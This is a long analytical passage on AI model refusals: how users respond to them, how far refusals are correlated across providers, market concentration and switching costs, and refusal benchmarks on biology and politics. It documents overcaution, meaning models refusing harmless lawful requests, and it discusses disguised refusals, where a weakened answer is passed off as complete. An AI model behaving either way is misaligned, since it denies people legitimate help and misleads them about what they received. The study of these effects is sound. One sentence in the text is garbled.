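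Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people do after an AI model refuses. The same model will sometimes answer a prompt and sometimes refuse a nearly identical one, so comparing such cases in two large collections of chat logs comes close to an experiment. In 7 of the 13 samples large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

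The effect of a refusal depended on the users as well as the model. The drop after a GPT-4o refusal was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with many risky prompts. In a sample of GPT-3.5 users with many repeat visitors, people repeated the request or pushed it further in 78% of the messages they wrote after a refusal. This fits the earlier worry that refusals stop hesitant people more than determined ones, although Kireyev did not set out to test that.

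None of these figures can be used as t. Kireyev measured whether people carried on in the same chat, and someone who left may have given up or switched to a competitor. People who carried on were asking the same system again rather than another provider, and some of them got what it had just refused because a model's answers vary by chance. The logs also came from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. A better study would follow the same people across several providers, but the companies that hold the data have little reason to share it.

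### Substitutes that are worse or late

A willing provider is a substitute only if it can do the work well enough and the user can reach it in time. The easiest way to account for this is to count fewer providers. If only two of the four have a model good enough for the job, the chance that both refuse is 12%. The chance is also 12% if all four are good enough but the user has time to try only two, perhaps because signing up with each one takes a day and her filing is due in two days.

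Sometimes a substitute is usable but worse. Of the 200 users whom the first provider refuses, 130 get help from another if they keep asking. If that help is worth 90% as much to them, their combined loss equals 13 failed requests. This is much smaller than the loss to the 70 who get nothing, but a whole industry would notice it.

A substitute may also appear later, when a provider relaxes its policy or an open-weight model becomes good enough. If that takes three months and 40% of the 70 users can't wait that long, the refusals amount to a veto for 28 people and a delay for the other 42. If the wait were ten years, the same refusals would veto all 70 requests. The number of vetoes therefore depends partly on events that no provider controls and users can't predict.

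### One willing provider is enough

One willing provider is enough to prevent a veto, but if the request is dangerous, one can also be enough to cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers N people who could each take an action that would affect everybody. All of them want what is best, but each judges the action separately and may be mistaken. The outcome therefore depends on whoever is most optimistic about the action. If it is in fact harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, this reaches about 50% with only four people, although each alone would probably have held back.

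Suppose a request deserves refusal and each provider refuses it 95% of the time. If the providers decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 18.5% with four providers and 34% with eight. If their refusals are correlated at r = 0.5, the chance with four providers falls to 10%. A higher r makes collective restraint more effective, which a regulator may want, but it also makes all the providers more likely to refuse the same legitimate request, so users may want a lower r.

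Bostrom and colleagues extend the curse to cases in which any one person can spoil a plan, such as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council voting against a resolution. Companies in a chain have this power, but competing AI providers don't, because the user needs only one of them to agree. If an application maker, the company whose model it uses and a payment processor must all consent, and each independently refuses 5% of the time, the user fails about 14% of the time. Valve's trouble with its adult games came from such a chain. The user's risk rises with each company added to the chain and falls as competitors are added.

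They propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. One way is to share information first. Another is for each person to ask what she should believe if her judgment were decisive, which would mean that everybody else disagreed with her. Or the group can take a majority vote and abide by it.

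Suppose five AI providers decide independently whether to help with a request. If each refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, at least one helps in 22.6% of cases, but a majority would approve it in only 0.12%. If each refuses a harmless request 20% of the time, all five refuse it in 0.03% of cases, but a majority would refuse it in 5.8%. Requiring a majority vote would therefore make the dangerous request about 200 times less likely to succeed and the harmless one about 180 times more likely to fail.

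To know whether conforming is wise, a provider therefore has to tell the two kinds of request apart, and providers refuse different things because they disagree about which requests are which. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress has come from people who defied their peers, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They also note that a vote restricted to those able to act leaves out everyone the action affects. A vote among providers would leave out their users.

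Their argument is strongest for a request that could gravely harm many people who have no say in it. It has little force for a lawful request that mostly affects the person making it, because agreeing to it doesn't impose a risk on the rest of the world. In cases between these, a provider that learns that all the others have refused has some reason to re-examine the request. The strength of that reason depends on why they refused. If four companies examined the request separately and came to the same view, their refusals are good evidence that something is wrong with it, but if they all bought the same filter, or all fear the same official, their refusals provide little more evidence than one would.

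## How few AI providers there are and how hard it is to switch

The calculations above assumed that every user has the same small number of providers. In practice the number depends on the request. Somebody who wants a letter translated can choose from hundreds of models, while somebody doing difficult security research may find only two that can help, and both may refuse her as a customer.

### Counting providers for a particular request

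*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the best count of AI models on sale. It uses records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to many different models. Two of the four economists who wrote it worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, which both sell access to AI models. During 2025 the number of models available rose from about 250 to about 650, the number of organisations creating them from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running them for customers from 27 to 90.

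These totals overstate the choice available. One company may offer a dozen models that all follow the same refusal policy, and some of the 85 creators only modify models others trained. Most of the newcomers make open-weight models, and the number of companies that don't release their models' weights hardly changed.

For everyday work, there are still plenty of substitutes. Demirer and colleagues found that people use quite weak models for translation and role-play, while programmers prefer models close to the frontier. Most use on both marketplaces went to models well below the best available. So if one frontier provider refuses to translate something, a person can try dozens of others without losing much quality.

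A slightly weaker model can do much worse on a long, hard task. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 61% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 8%. A user might barely notice the difference on a short question, but the weaker model is no substitute for the stronger one on this task.

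Companies also keep some capabilities from most of their customers. OpenAI reserves the advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for approved customers, and Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only to customers it has approved. The number of substitutes therefore depends on who is asking as well as on the request. A tester checking whether an old hospital device can be broken into might have two suppliers if she works for a large security firm that both companies have approved, while a freelancer hired by a small hospital for the same job may have none.

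Approving users in advance resembles client selection, since the company decides whom to serve before it sees the work. It is better for users than refusing everybody, and it is a sensible compromise for capabilities that could do serious damage. But an applicant has to prove who she is and wait for approval. If her provider drops her, she must pass another company's checks before she can use its model, and approval may come too late for her work.

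Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months, and that none of the ten most used models at the end of 2025 had existed ten months earlier. The price of using models as capable as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. So several companies will probably soon be able to handle a request that only one can handle today, and for a user who can wait, a refusal now means a delay. But someone defending a computer network against attackers who already have the newest models can't wait for other companies to catch up.

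### Market shares and the concentration index

Competition authorities usually judge how concentrated a market is from each firm's share of it. For AI, the published shares come largely from investors in the companies being ranked. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, put Anthropic first among business customers in mid-2025, and it has invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*, 2025). A survey in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI first by a wide margin, and a16z has invested in OpenAI.

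| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups | Share of use in working products | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| a16z, late 2025 | 100 technology chiefs of very large companies | Share of spending on models | 56% | not given | not given |
| The same 100, looking ahead to 2026 | | Expected share | 53% | 18% | 18% |

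The expected shares come from EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Investors' interests may have influenced these surveys, but their samples and questions also differed. Menlo included startups and measured use, whereas a16z asked only very large companies and measured spending. Both samples are small, and neither covers people who use a chatbot at home.

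A May 2026 headline in The Information, *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, suggests that the two companies dominate the market more than either survey implies. But the figure covers only startups, so it leaves out Google and other established firms, which are among the most likely substitutes when Anthropic or OpenAI refuses.

Regulators often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share alone would suggest. Menlo's survey also gave Meta 9% and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, 1%, so the sum is

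32² + 25² + 20² + 9² + 1² = 1,024 + 625 + 400 + 81 + 1 = 2,131.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. The firms that hold 87% of the market contribute 2,131. The other 13% adds at most 169, if one firm holds all of it, so the index is between 2,131 and 2,300. The 2023 American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Using a16z's figures, OpenAI's 56% share would contribute 3,136 by itself.

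The index is useful for judging whether firms could raise prices or whether a merger would harm customers, but it can mislead anyone trying to predict vetoes. Suppose five firms each have a fifth of the market and all use the same filter. Their index is 2,000, lower than the figure from Menlo's survey, but if one firm refuses a request, the others will too. Suppose instead that one firm has 95% of the market and a rival has 5%. The index is 9,050, close to that of a monopoly, but a user refused by the large firm can still get help if the small one is capable and accepts the request.

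The Herfindahl-Hirschman index uses only firms' market shares, so four equal firms score 2,500 whether they decide independently what to refuse or always refuse the same requests. Shares also don't show which firms can do a particular job. Concentration still matters, because it determines how many people turn first to a company with an unusually strict policy.

Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), explain why the number of frontier providers may stay small. Training a frontier model is very expensive but answering one more request is cheap, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost further than a newcomer can. One model can also serve many industries. They describe competition among the leading developers as fierce but fear that the market might tip towards one or two of them. They also worry about developers that control something their rivals need,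 such as cloud computing, or something their customers already use. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority raised similar concerns in 2024 about partnerships and investments linking the same few technology companies.

OpenAI, the early leader, has not come to dominate the market. Menlo estimated that its share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. So far competition has changed the ranking of the leading companies more than it has added to their number. Competition authorities can help preserve this rivalry, for example by blocking a merger between two providers, but they can't easily stop separate companies from declining the same requests.

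### What it costs to switch

A consumer can often try another provider within minutes by opening a second app, and many apps are free for light use. She may have to explain the problem again, since the new system has no record of the earlier conversation, and she may have to pay for a better model, but these burdens are mostly small. Her main difficulty is knowing that another system might answer. As the earlier calculation showed, a willing provider doesn't help someone who stops after the first refusal.

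For a business, switching takes longer because its software and staff depend on a particular model. It may also have signed a contract, checked how the supplier handles confidential data and spent weeks testing the model's answers. Even replacing one model with another from the same company takes some work. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave businesses six months' notice that it would retire several models. Software that still calls a retired model gets an error message, and versions that customers have trained further on their own examples stop working on the same day. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text it reads and two and a half times as much for the text it writes.

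Switching models is usually easy technically, because most programs need only a new model name and perhaps a changed setting. Testing takes longer, because the business has to find out whether the new model makes different mistakes. Changing companies also requires a new contract and new security checks. A business can manage all this over six months, but a refusal in the middle of a job comes without warning.

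A business that already uses two providers has done most of the work of switching. In a16z's survey, 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in working products and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about a quarter to about half between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of these firms sent over 90% of their use to a single model, which suggests they were experimenting with the others more than relying on them.

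These figures are an imperfect guide to how many firms could turn elsewhere after a refusal. They count models, so a firm with two OpenAI models appears to have a choice, although one refusal policy may cover both. Azure did not yet sell Anthropic's models during the period studied, so records from Azure alone would miss a firm that bought them from another seller. A firm with a second account it rarely uses is also better prepared than one with none.

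Evidence on prices suggests that users don't switch providers very readily. Several companies may run the same model and charge different prices for it. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one of them raised its price by 10%, use of the model through that company fell by slightly more than 10%. That is a modest response given that the identical model is available elsewhere, and moving to a different model is harder. But these estimates are preliminary and concern small, day-to-day price changes. A refusal makes a request unavailable from that provider at any price, and we can't infer from small price changes how customers would respond to that.

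Customers also seem to stay with a company when it releases a new model. Anthropic's new models took most of their use from its older ones. An earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), notes that limited computing power may also restrict how many customers one provider can take. If a large provider suddenly stopped accepting a common kind of work, even willing rivals might be unable to serve everyone at once.

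Customers can leave an AI provider quickly when switching is easy. The investor Tunguz (2026) reported that use of xAI's models through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models, reached nearly 6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a week in late 2025 and had fallen by 90% by April 2026. He attributed the fall to competition. Few customers will find better conditions for switching, and a bank that has built one company's model into its own systems could hardly leave as quickly.

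Businesses may not think about refusals when they choose a supplier. In a 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), organisations most often said they changed models for security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). A company that chose its model for these reasons may learn only later that the model refuses some of the company's work.

OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model to take over under set conditions, which could make switching to a second provider almost automatic. This works well when a model is out of service, because the software receives an error. But a refusal may arrive as ordinary text, which a program may treat as a finished answer unless the developer has planned for refusals.

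People who use a product with one model built in, such as an accounting program or a customer service tool, have the least control because they usually can't change the model. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated in December that more than half of businesses' AI spending went to applications, so many people use models this way at work. A product's name may also hide where its model came from. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, the code editor Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

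If such a product declines a request, the refusal may come from the original developer's training, from changes made by the product's maker or from a filter that either company added. The user can't tell which, so she doesn't know whether a rival product would behave differently. The quickest remedy is often to ask a general chatbot instead, but an employee whose company forbids outside tools may not be able to.

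### OpenAI and Cursor

Developers liked Cursor partly because it let them choose between several companies' models. In June 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI company, xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. Until the shutoff, Cursor would keep the models it had but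 receive no new ones.

A lawyer might similarly withdraw because someone she distrusts has bought her corporate client. But Cursor had many thousands of users, and OpenAI did not accuse them of anything. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision would affect developers most.

Cursor users had several ways around OpenAI's departure, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). They could connect their own OpenAI account to the editor, though this would cost extra and cover only some of Cursor's features. They could also install Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, inside the editor, or pick another model from Cursor's list, such as Claude.

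The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reported that Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had a reason to play down the loss, and a share of traffic doesn't show how many developers relied on OpenAI for their hardest problems. He also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure", which was risky because OpenAI sells a competing product. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted OpenAI's withdrawal as a competitive move that strengthened Codex. This is compatible with OpenAI's stated reason, since a company can distrust a customer and also gain from losing it.

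The shutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. At the end of the month SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement for the editor to offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their output, but the companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

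OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product that had just cost it $60 billion. If these guesses are right, OpenAI changed its position because SpaceX was a valuable customer. An individual whose request a model refuses doesn't have that bargaining power.

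OpenAI's decision was far from a veto, because a developer who needed Astra could go to OpenAI directly. It did cause some delay, since Astra came out in September and Cursor's own service could not offer it until the December agreement. Cursor's users had good substitutes partly because the editor had always offered several companies' models. That choice could still narrow for other reasons. UA.News reported in November that Cursor had told two US House committees it would consider phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

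### Telling the user about a refusal

OpenAI gave Cursor's users 76 days' notice of the proposed shutoff and told them how to keep using its models, so they knew what they would lose and could plan. A person whose single request fails needs similar information, but a model can easily leave it out.

Suppose the tester asks a model for a program that checks whether the hospital device has a known weakness. If the model declines, she will look for another tool. If it instead leaves out the step that matters and presents the program as complete, she will run it, find no weakness and report that the device is safe. This is worse than a refusal because she stops looking and the hospital relies on a false result.

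In the earlier example of 1,000 users and four providers with a correlation of 0.5, the first provider refused 200 people, and 70 of them still had nothing after asking the other three. Suppose the first provider disguises half of its refusals as ordinary answers, while the other three refuse openly. A hundred people accept a weak answer and don't ask another provider. Of the other hundred, 35 are refused by all four providers. The number without real help rises from 70 to 135, although no provider's willingness to help has changed.

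Both leading companies have published rules that bear on this. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave, tells Claude to be open about declining and treats a deliberately weakened answer passed off as its best work as a form of dishonesty. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons, but by default it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, even when a business has built Claude into its own product and restricted what it may discuss. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says that by default its models should not mislead users, whether by making false statements or by deliberately leaving out something that would materially change what the user believes. A weakened answer that looks complete would normally break that rule.

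Anthropic is right to separate the refusal from the reasons for it. A detailed explanation could teach a malicious user how to reword a dangerous request, while a plain refusal reveals much less. He still learns from a plain refusal that he should try another provider, so some people might prefer to fool him when the danger is grave. But a model usually can't tell him from the hospital's tester, and if users knew that models sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, they would have reason to doubt the correct ones too.

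The rules guide only the model's own behaviour. A company can still put a separate filter in front of the model or send certain requests to a weaker model, and only the company can make sure the user knows about it. A product's maker can also replace the model's explanation with a vague error message. A user may mistake this for a technical fault and try the same provider again.

A user also can't easily tell whether a model is withholding help or isn't good enough. If the tester's program fails, the model may have held something back or made a mistake. She could compare its work with another provider's answer to the same request, which is a good reason to keep a second account. But if the first program appears to work, she has little reason to ask for another.

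## How far AI providers refuse the same things

A second account helps a refused user only if the second provider accepts the request that the first one declined. Researchers have sent identical requests to many models and found wide disagreement over whether to refuse requests about biology and politics, but a good deal of agreement on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Biological research

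The most detailed comparison is *RefusalBench*, which researchers at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence ran in May 2026. They wrote 141 requests for help with protein research, in 47 sets of three. Only the biological target differed within each set. In one set, the user wanted to design a protein that would bind to a harmless human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the American government tightly controls. The researchers sent each request five times to each of 19 models, and a panel of other AI models judged whether the answers were refusals.

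| Model | Refusals: human target | Refusals: dangerous germ | Refusals: tightly controlled germ or toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
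| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other companies' models. Odds are the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of an answer, so a 50% refusal rate means odds of 1 and a 75% rate means odds of 3. The 95% confidence interval is 15 to 30 if it accounts only for the choice of prompts, and 6 to 78 if it also accounts for the small number of models tested, four of which were Anthropic's. The wider interval is the right one here because the question is how companies differ.

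The ratio describes Anthropic's service rather than Claude's own judgement. The panel recorded a safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, which suggests that a filter blocked the requests. Rewording the general instructions sent with the requests hardly changed Anthropic's overall refusal rates, but it changed those of three other companies' models by 27 to 87 percentage points. With those companies, a user may therefore find a substitute by describing herself differently.

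The table also shows limits on how often the models refused the same request. Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 answered 8.5%, 23.4% and 42.1% of the requests about harmless human proteins. Even if no two of them answered the same request, together they answered only 74%, so a researcher limited to these three would be refused by all of them at least 26% of the time. If the researcher can also use Grok 4.20, joint refusals fall to 3% at most. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every request about the tightly controlled germs and toxins, so a researcher with only Claude and GPT-5.5 would get no answer to the 87.7% of those requests that GPT-5.5 refused.

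Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of those requests, but it answered only 16% of them in full. Most of its other answers left something out. *RefusalBench* did not test whether the answers were correct, so the low refusal rates of Mistral and DeepSeek don't show that their models are adequate substitutes. A refusal can also do more harm when the model is running a long automated job. In another test cited in *RefusalBench*, three of six frontier models refused every protein-design task, and the work could not continue.

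Models sometimes refuse different things altogether. DeepSeek R1, another DeepSeek model, refused very little, and most of what it refused was harmless programming work. Its refusals were negatively correlated with Claude's. This is the best case for a user with accounts at both providers, because a request refused by one model was, if anything, less likely to be refused by the other.

One company's update can change these figures quickly. When Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, its service began refusing 23 more of the 141 requests, 21 of them about harmless human proteins, and continued to refuse all those it had refused before. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since the test, so the table is better for seeing how much providers can differ than for choosing one now for biology work.

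### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared how seven AI models responded to about 1,100 requests that look harmful but are not. AI models wrote the requests, and human annotators selected the ones that a model could answer safely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, while GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. The percentages differ because Claude refused about 13% fewer requests in total than GPT-4.5.

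Some of this overlap would happen by chance, because GPT-4.5 refused more than half of the requests. If it refused 55%, which is only a guess, Claude would have refused about 48% of all requests. Had the two decided independently, Claude would also have refused about 48% of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, but it refused 67% of them. The correlation would be about 0.4, close to the 0.5 in the earlier examples.

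Zhang and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-32B or DeepSeek-V3 refused a request, the other models usually refused it too, with overlaps above 80%. This is bad for users because every provider refuses them almost as often as the most permissive one does.

None of these figures shows how often every provider would refuse an ordinary user's request. Zhang and colleagues kept a request only if at least one of four models had refused it. This is a sensible way to find difficult cases, but refusal rates from such a sample would overstate how often models refuse requests in general. A model's refusal rate can also differ greatly between sets of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 58% of the FalseReject requests but only 8.5% of those in OR-Bench, an earlier collection of harmless requests that sound harmful.

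Even the correlation depends on the mix of requests. Suppose that for every FalseReject request, people make 99 ordinary ones that neither GPT-4.5 nor Claude would refuse. Under the same guess as before, both would refuse only about 0.4% of all requests, but the correlation would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 because they would agree on all the easy ones. Figures for difficult requests are therefore more useful to someone with a difficult request. To find the rate for ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of real requests.

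*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports newer data. In August 2026, six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received the same 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. About three-quarters of the prompts were harmless, 601 were harmful and the rest were controversial. Each model refused between 790 and 1,990 of all the prompts, and a separate filter blocked another 794 requests to Claude Opus 5.

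Jordan also sent the refused prompts, apart from the harmful ones, to the same model four more times. Models clearly refused some of the new attempts and not others in only 399 of about 4,500 cases. This suggests that asking the same provider again seldom helps.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the lawful requests that all the leading models refuse. Jordan plans to release the individual results, which would let researchers make such a count for these six models, though only for test prompts.

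### Politics and social issues

The developer's country affects refusals more on politics than on biology. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed what 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia wrote about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The models refused 3.3% of the time, but some refused much more often when the person came from the developer's own country.

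Some models left things out instead of refusing. Noels and colleagues recorded an omission when a model did not mention an achievement or crime that most other models mentioned. Like a disguised refusal, an omission gives the user no reason to ask another provider.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested the effect of country more directly by giving ten models the same political request and changing only whether it concerned China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse the version about China. They were especially unlikely to help people organise, even for a peaceful event in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that censors care more about collective action than about criticism.

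Whether Chinese models refused more political requests overall depended on which models Liu and colleagues included. *RefusalBench* detected no effect of country on biology, although it tested too few models to rule one out. Two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, were at opposite ends of its table. A user whose Chinese provider won't discuss a protest in China may easily find an American one that will, if she can reach it. People in China often can't, because the leading American companies don't officially offer their chatbots there.

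Models from one company can also differ widely in how often they refuse. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test about international conflicts, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, refused 21% of the prompts, and its smaller one, GPT-OSS-20B, refused 0.7%.

Refusals may also depend on what a model knows about the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) added short biographies to political questions and found that models declined the same question more often when the person seemed conservative. Meta's Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of the time for these users and 3.1% for the comparison group. Two people asking the same question may therefore have different numbers of substitutes. Tests that send only the question could easily miss this.

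Companies from different countries sometimes avoid the same political question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) counts DeepSeek from China, Grok and Claude from the United States, and Mistral from France among the models that often refuse to give a position on abortion. A person loses very little by not getting an AI model's opinion on abortion, but would lose much more if all these models refused to explain the law on it.

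In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked OpenAI and DeepSeek models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But in early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue anyone who sent the pills by post. The timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI had not announced a change.

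### Why refusals coincide or differ

Models learn from much of the same text, and they can pick up other people's censorship from it. Noels and colleagues cite research in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when the user wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. The models could reproduce some of China's rules without the companies adopting them.

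Developers also train models on one another's output. FalseReject, for example, includes training answers that DeepSeek R1 wrote, and any developer can use them. Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 FalseReject examples to 12,000 general ones and trained Llama-3 8B on the mixture. The share of harmless test requests that it answered, fully or in part, rose from 57% to 99%. If many developers used such data, their models might all stop refusing the same harmless requests. Shared data full of needless refusals could instead lead many models to refuse the same harmless requests.

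Shared lists of hazards are another possible cause. *FalseReject* takes its 44 categories from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models decline unsafe requests. The list includes terrorism and malware, but also medical advice, financial advice and "legal consulting advice". A developer who trained a model to refuse everything on the list would withhold help that many people need and can't afford to buy. No evidence here shows that any company has done this. But if several companies aimed for a high score on the same test, they could end up refusing the same lawful requests without discussing them.

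Fear of liability can have a similar effect. A company that answers a risky question may face a lawsuit or a fine, while one that refuses a legitimate question usually loses only the user's goodwill. Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to Chinese rules on political content, and it applies equally to an American company worried about liability in Texas. Industry bodies can also make refusal policies more alike. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety, and companies that study threats together will probably build similar defences.

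Competition pulls the other way, since a company can win customers by answering what others refuse. According to *RefusalBench*, frontier providers now compete openly to reduce needless refusals and claim lower rates for each new generation. Political pressure can work in either direction. China requires AI services to reflect "core socialist values". In July 2025, as Dai and colleagues describe, the Trump administration said that federal agencies should buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". These rules make Chinese and American models less alike, but may make models from the same country more alike. Someone who can use models from only one country benefits little from the differences between countries.

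### Uniform decisions

Philosophers and computer scientists worried about uniform decisions in hiring and lending before they turned to chatbots. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions by an algorithm are wrong mainly because of the scale of the exclusion, not the arbitrariness alone. An applicant rejected by one employer for a silly reason can apply to others, who will probably not share it. If all employers use the same algorithm, the same reason may keep him out of work altogether. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of this literature, describes the leviathan as a single outcome that becomes standard across a sector.

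An AI provider's odd rule of refusing, say, lock-picking questions is tolerable while its competitors have other odd rules. The rule becomes much harder to justify once they all adopt it, even though the provider applies it exactly as before.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can do harm by all using the same algorithm, even when it beats every other method available to each of them. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result, total welfare can fall because the firms all make the same mistakes. Each firm still has a reason to adopt the algorithm, since using a less accurate method on its own would leave it worse off.

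Suppose four providers each have a filter that wrongly blocks 10% of a certain kind of harmless request, and their mistakes are independent. All four then buy the same better filter, which wrongly blocks only 5%. Each provider now makes fewer mistakes, but the share of these requests that all four refuse rises from 0.01% to 5%, which makes a veto 500 times as likely.

Users who never try a second provider are still better off, because their chance of a wrongful refusal has halved. If each refused user has the same chance of trying the next provider, the separate filters leave fewer people without help only when that chance is above about 53%. Kleinberg and Raghavan's warning therefore matters most for people who are willing and able to try other providers. Others may reasonably prefer the filter that makes fewer mistakes.

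The companies might be able to avoid this trade-off. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) mentions research on the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models give conflicting results for the same person. Four filters could be equally good at blocking dangerous requests and still make different mistakes about harmless ones. A supplier could sell each provider a different version, with little loss of safety.

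In hiring data, Bommasani and colleagues found that some job applicants received bad outcomes from every system they dealt with, a pattern the researchers call outcome homogenization. *Systemizing Multiplicity* adds that systems' decisions can converge even when the systems share only some of their parts. This is relevant to AI products that look different but use the same model or filter.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting people out completely, and presents arguments on both sides about people's control over their own prospects. This doubt is reasonable where many separate decision-makers share the same prejudice anyway, as the white lawyers in the South did. It is less persuasive for AI, because tests have found large differences between providers that a common filter would remove. A single filter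 would also be easier to evade, since a user who found wording that got past it could use it everywhere.

### Vetoes that companies intend and vetoes that nobody chose

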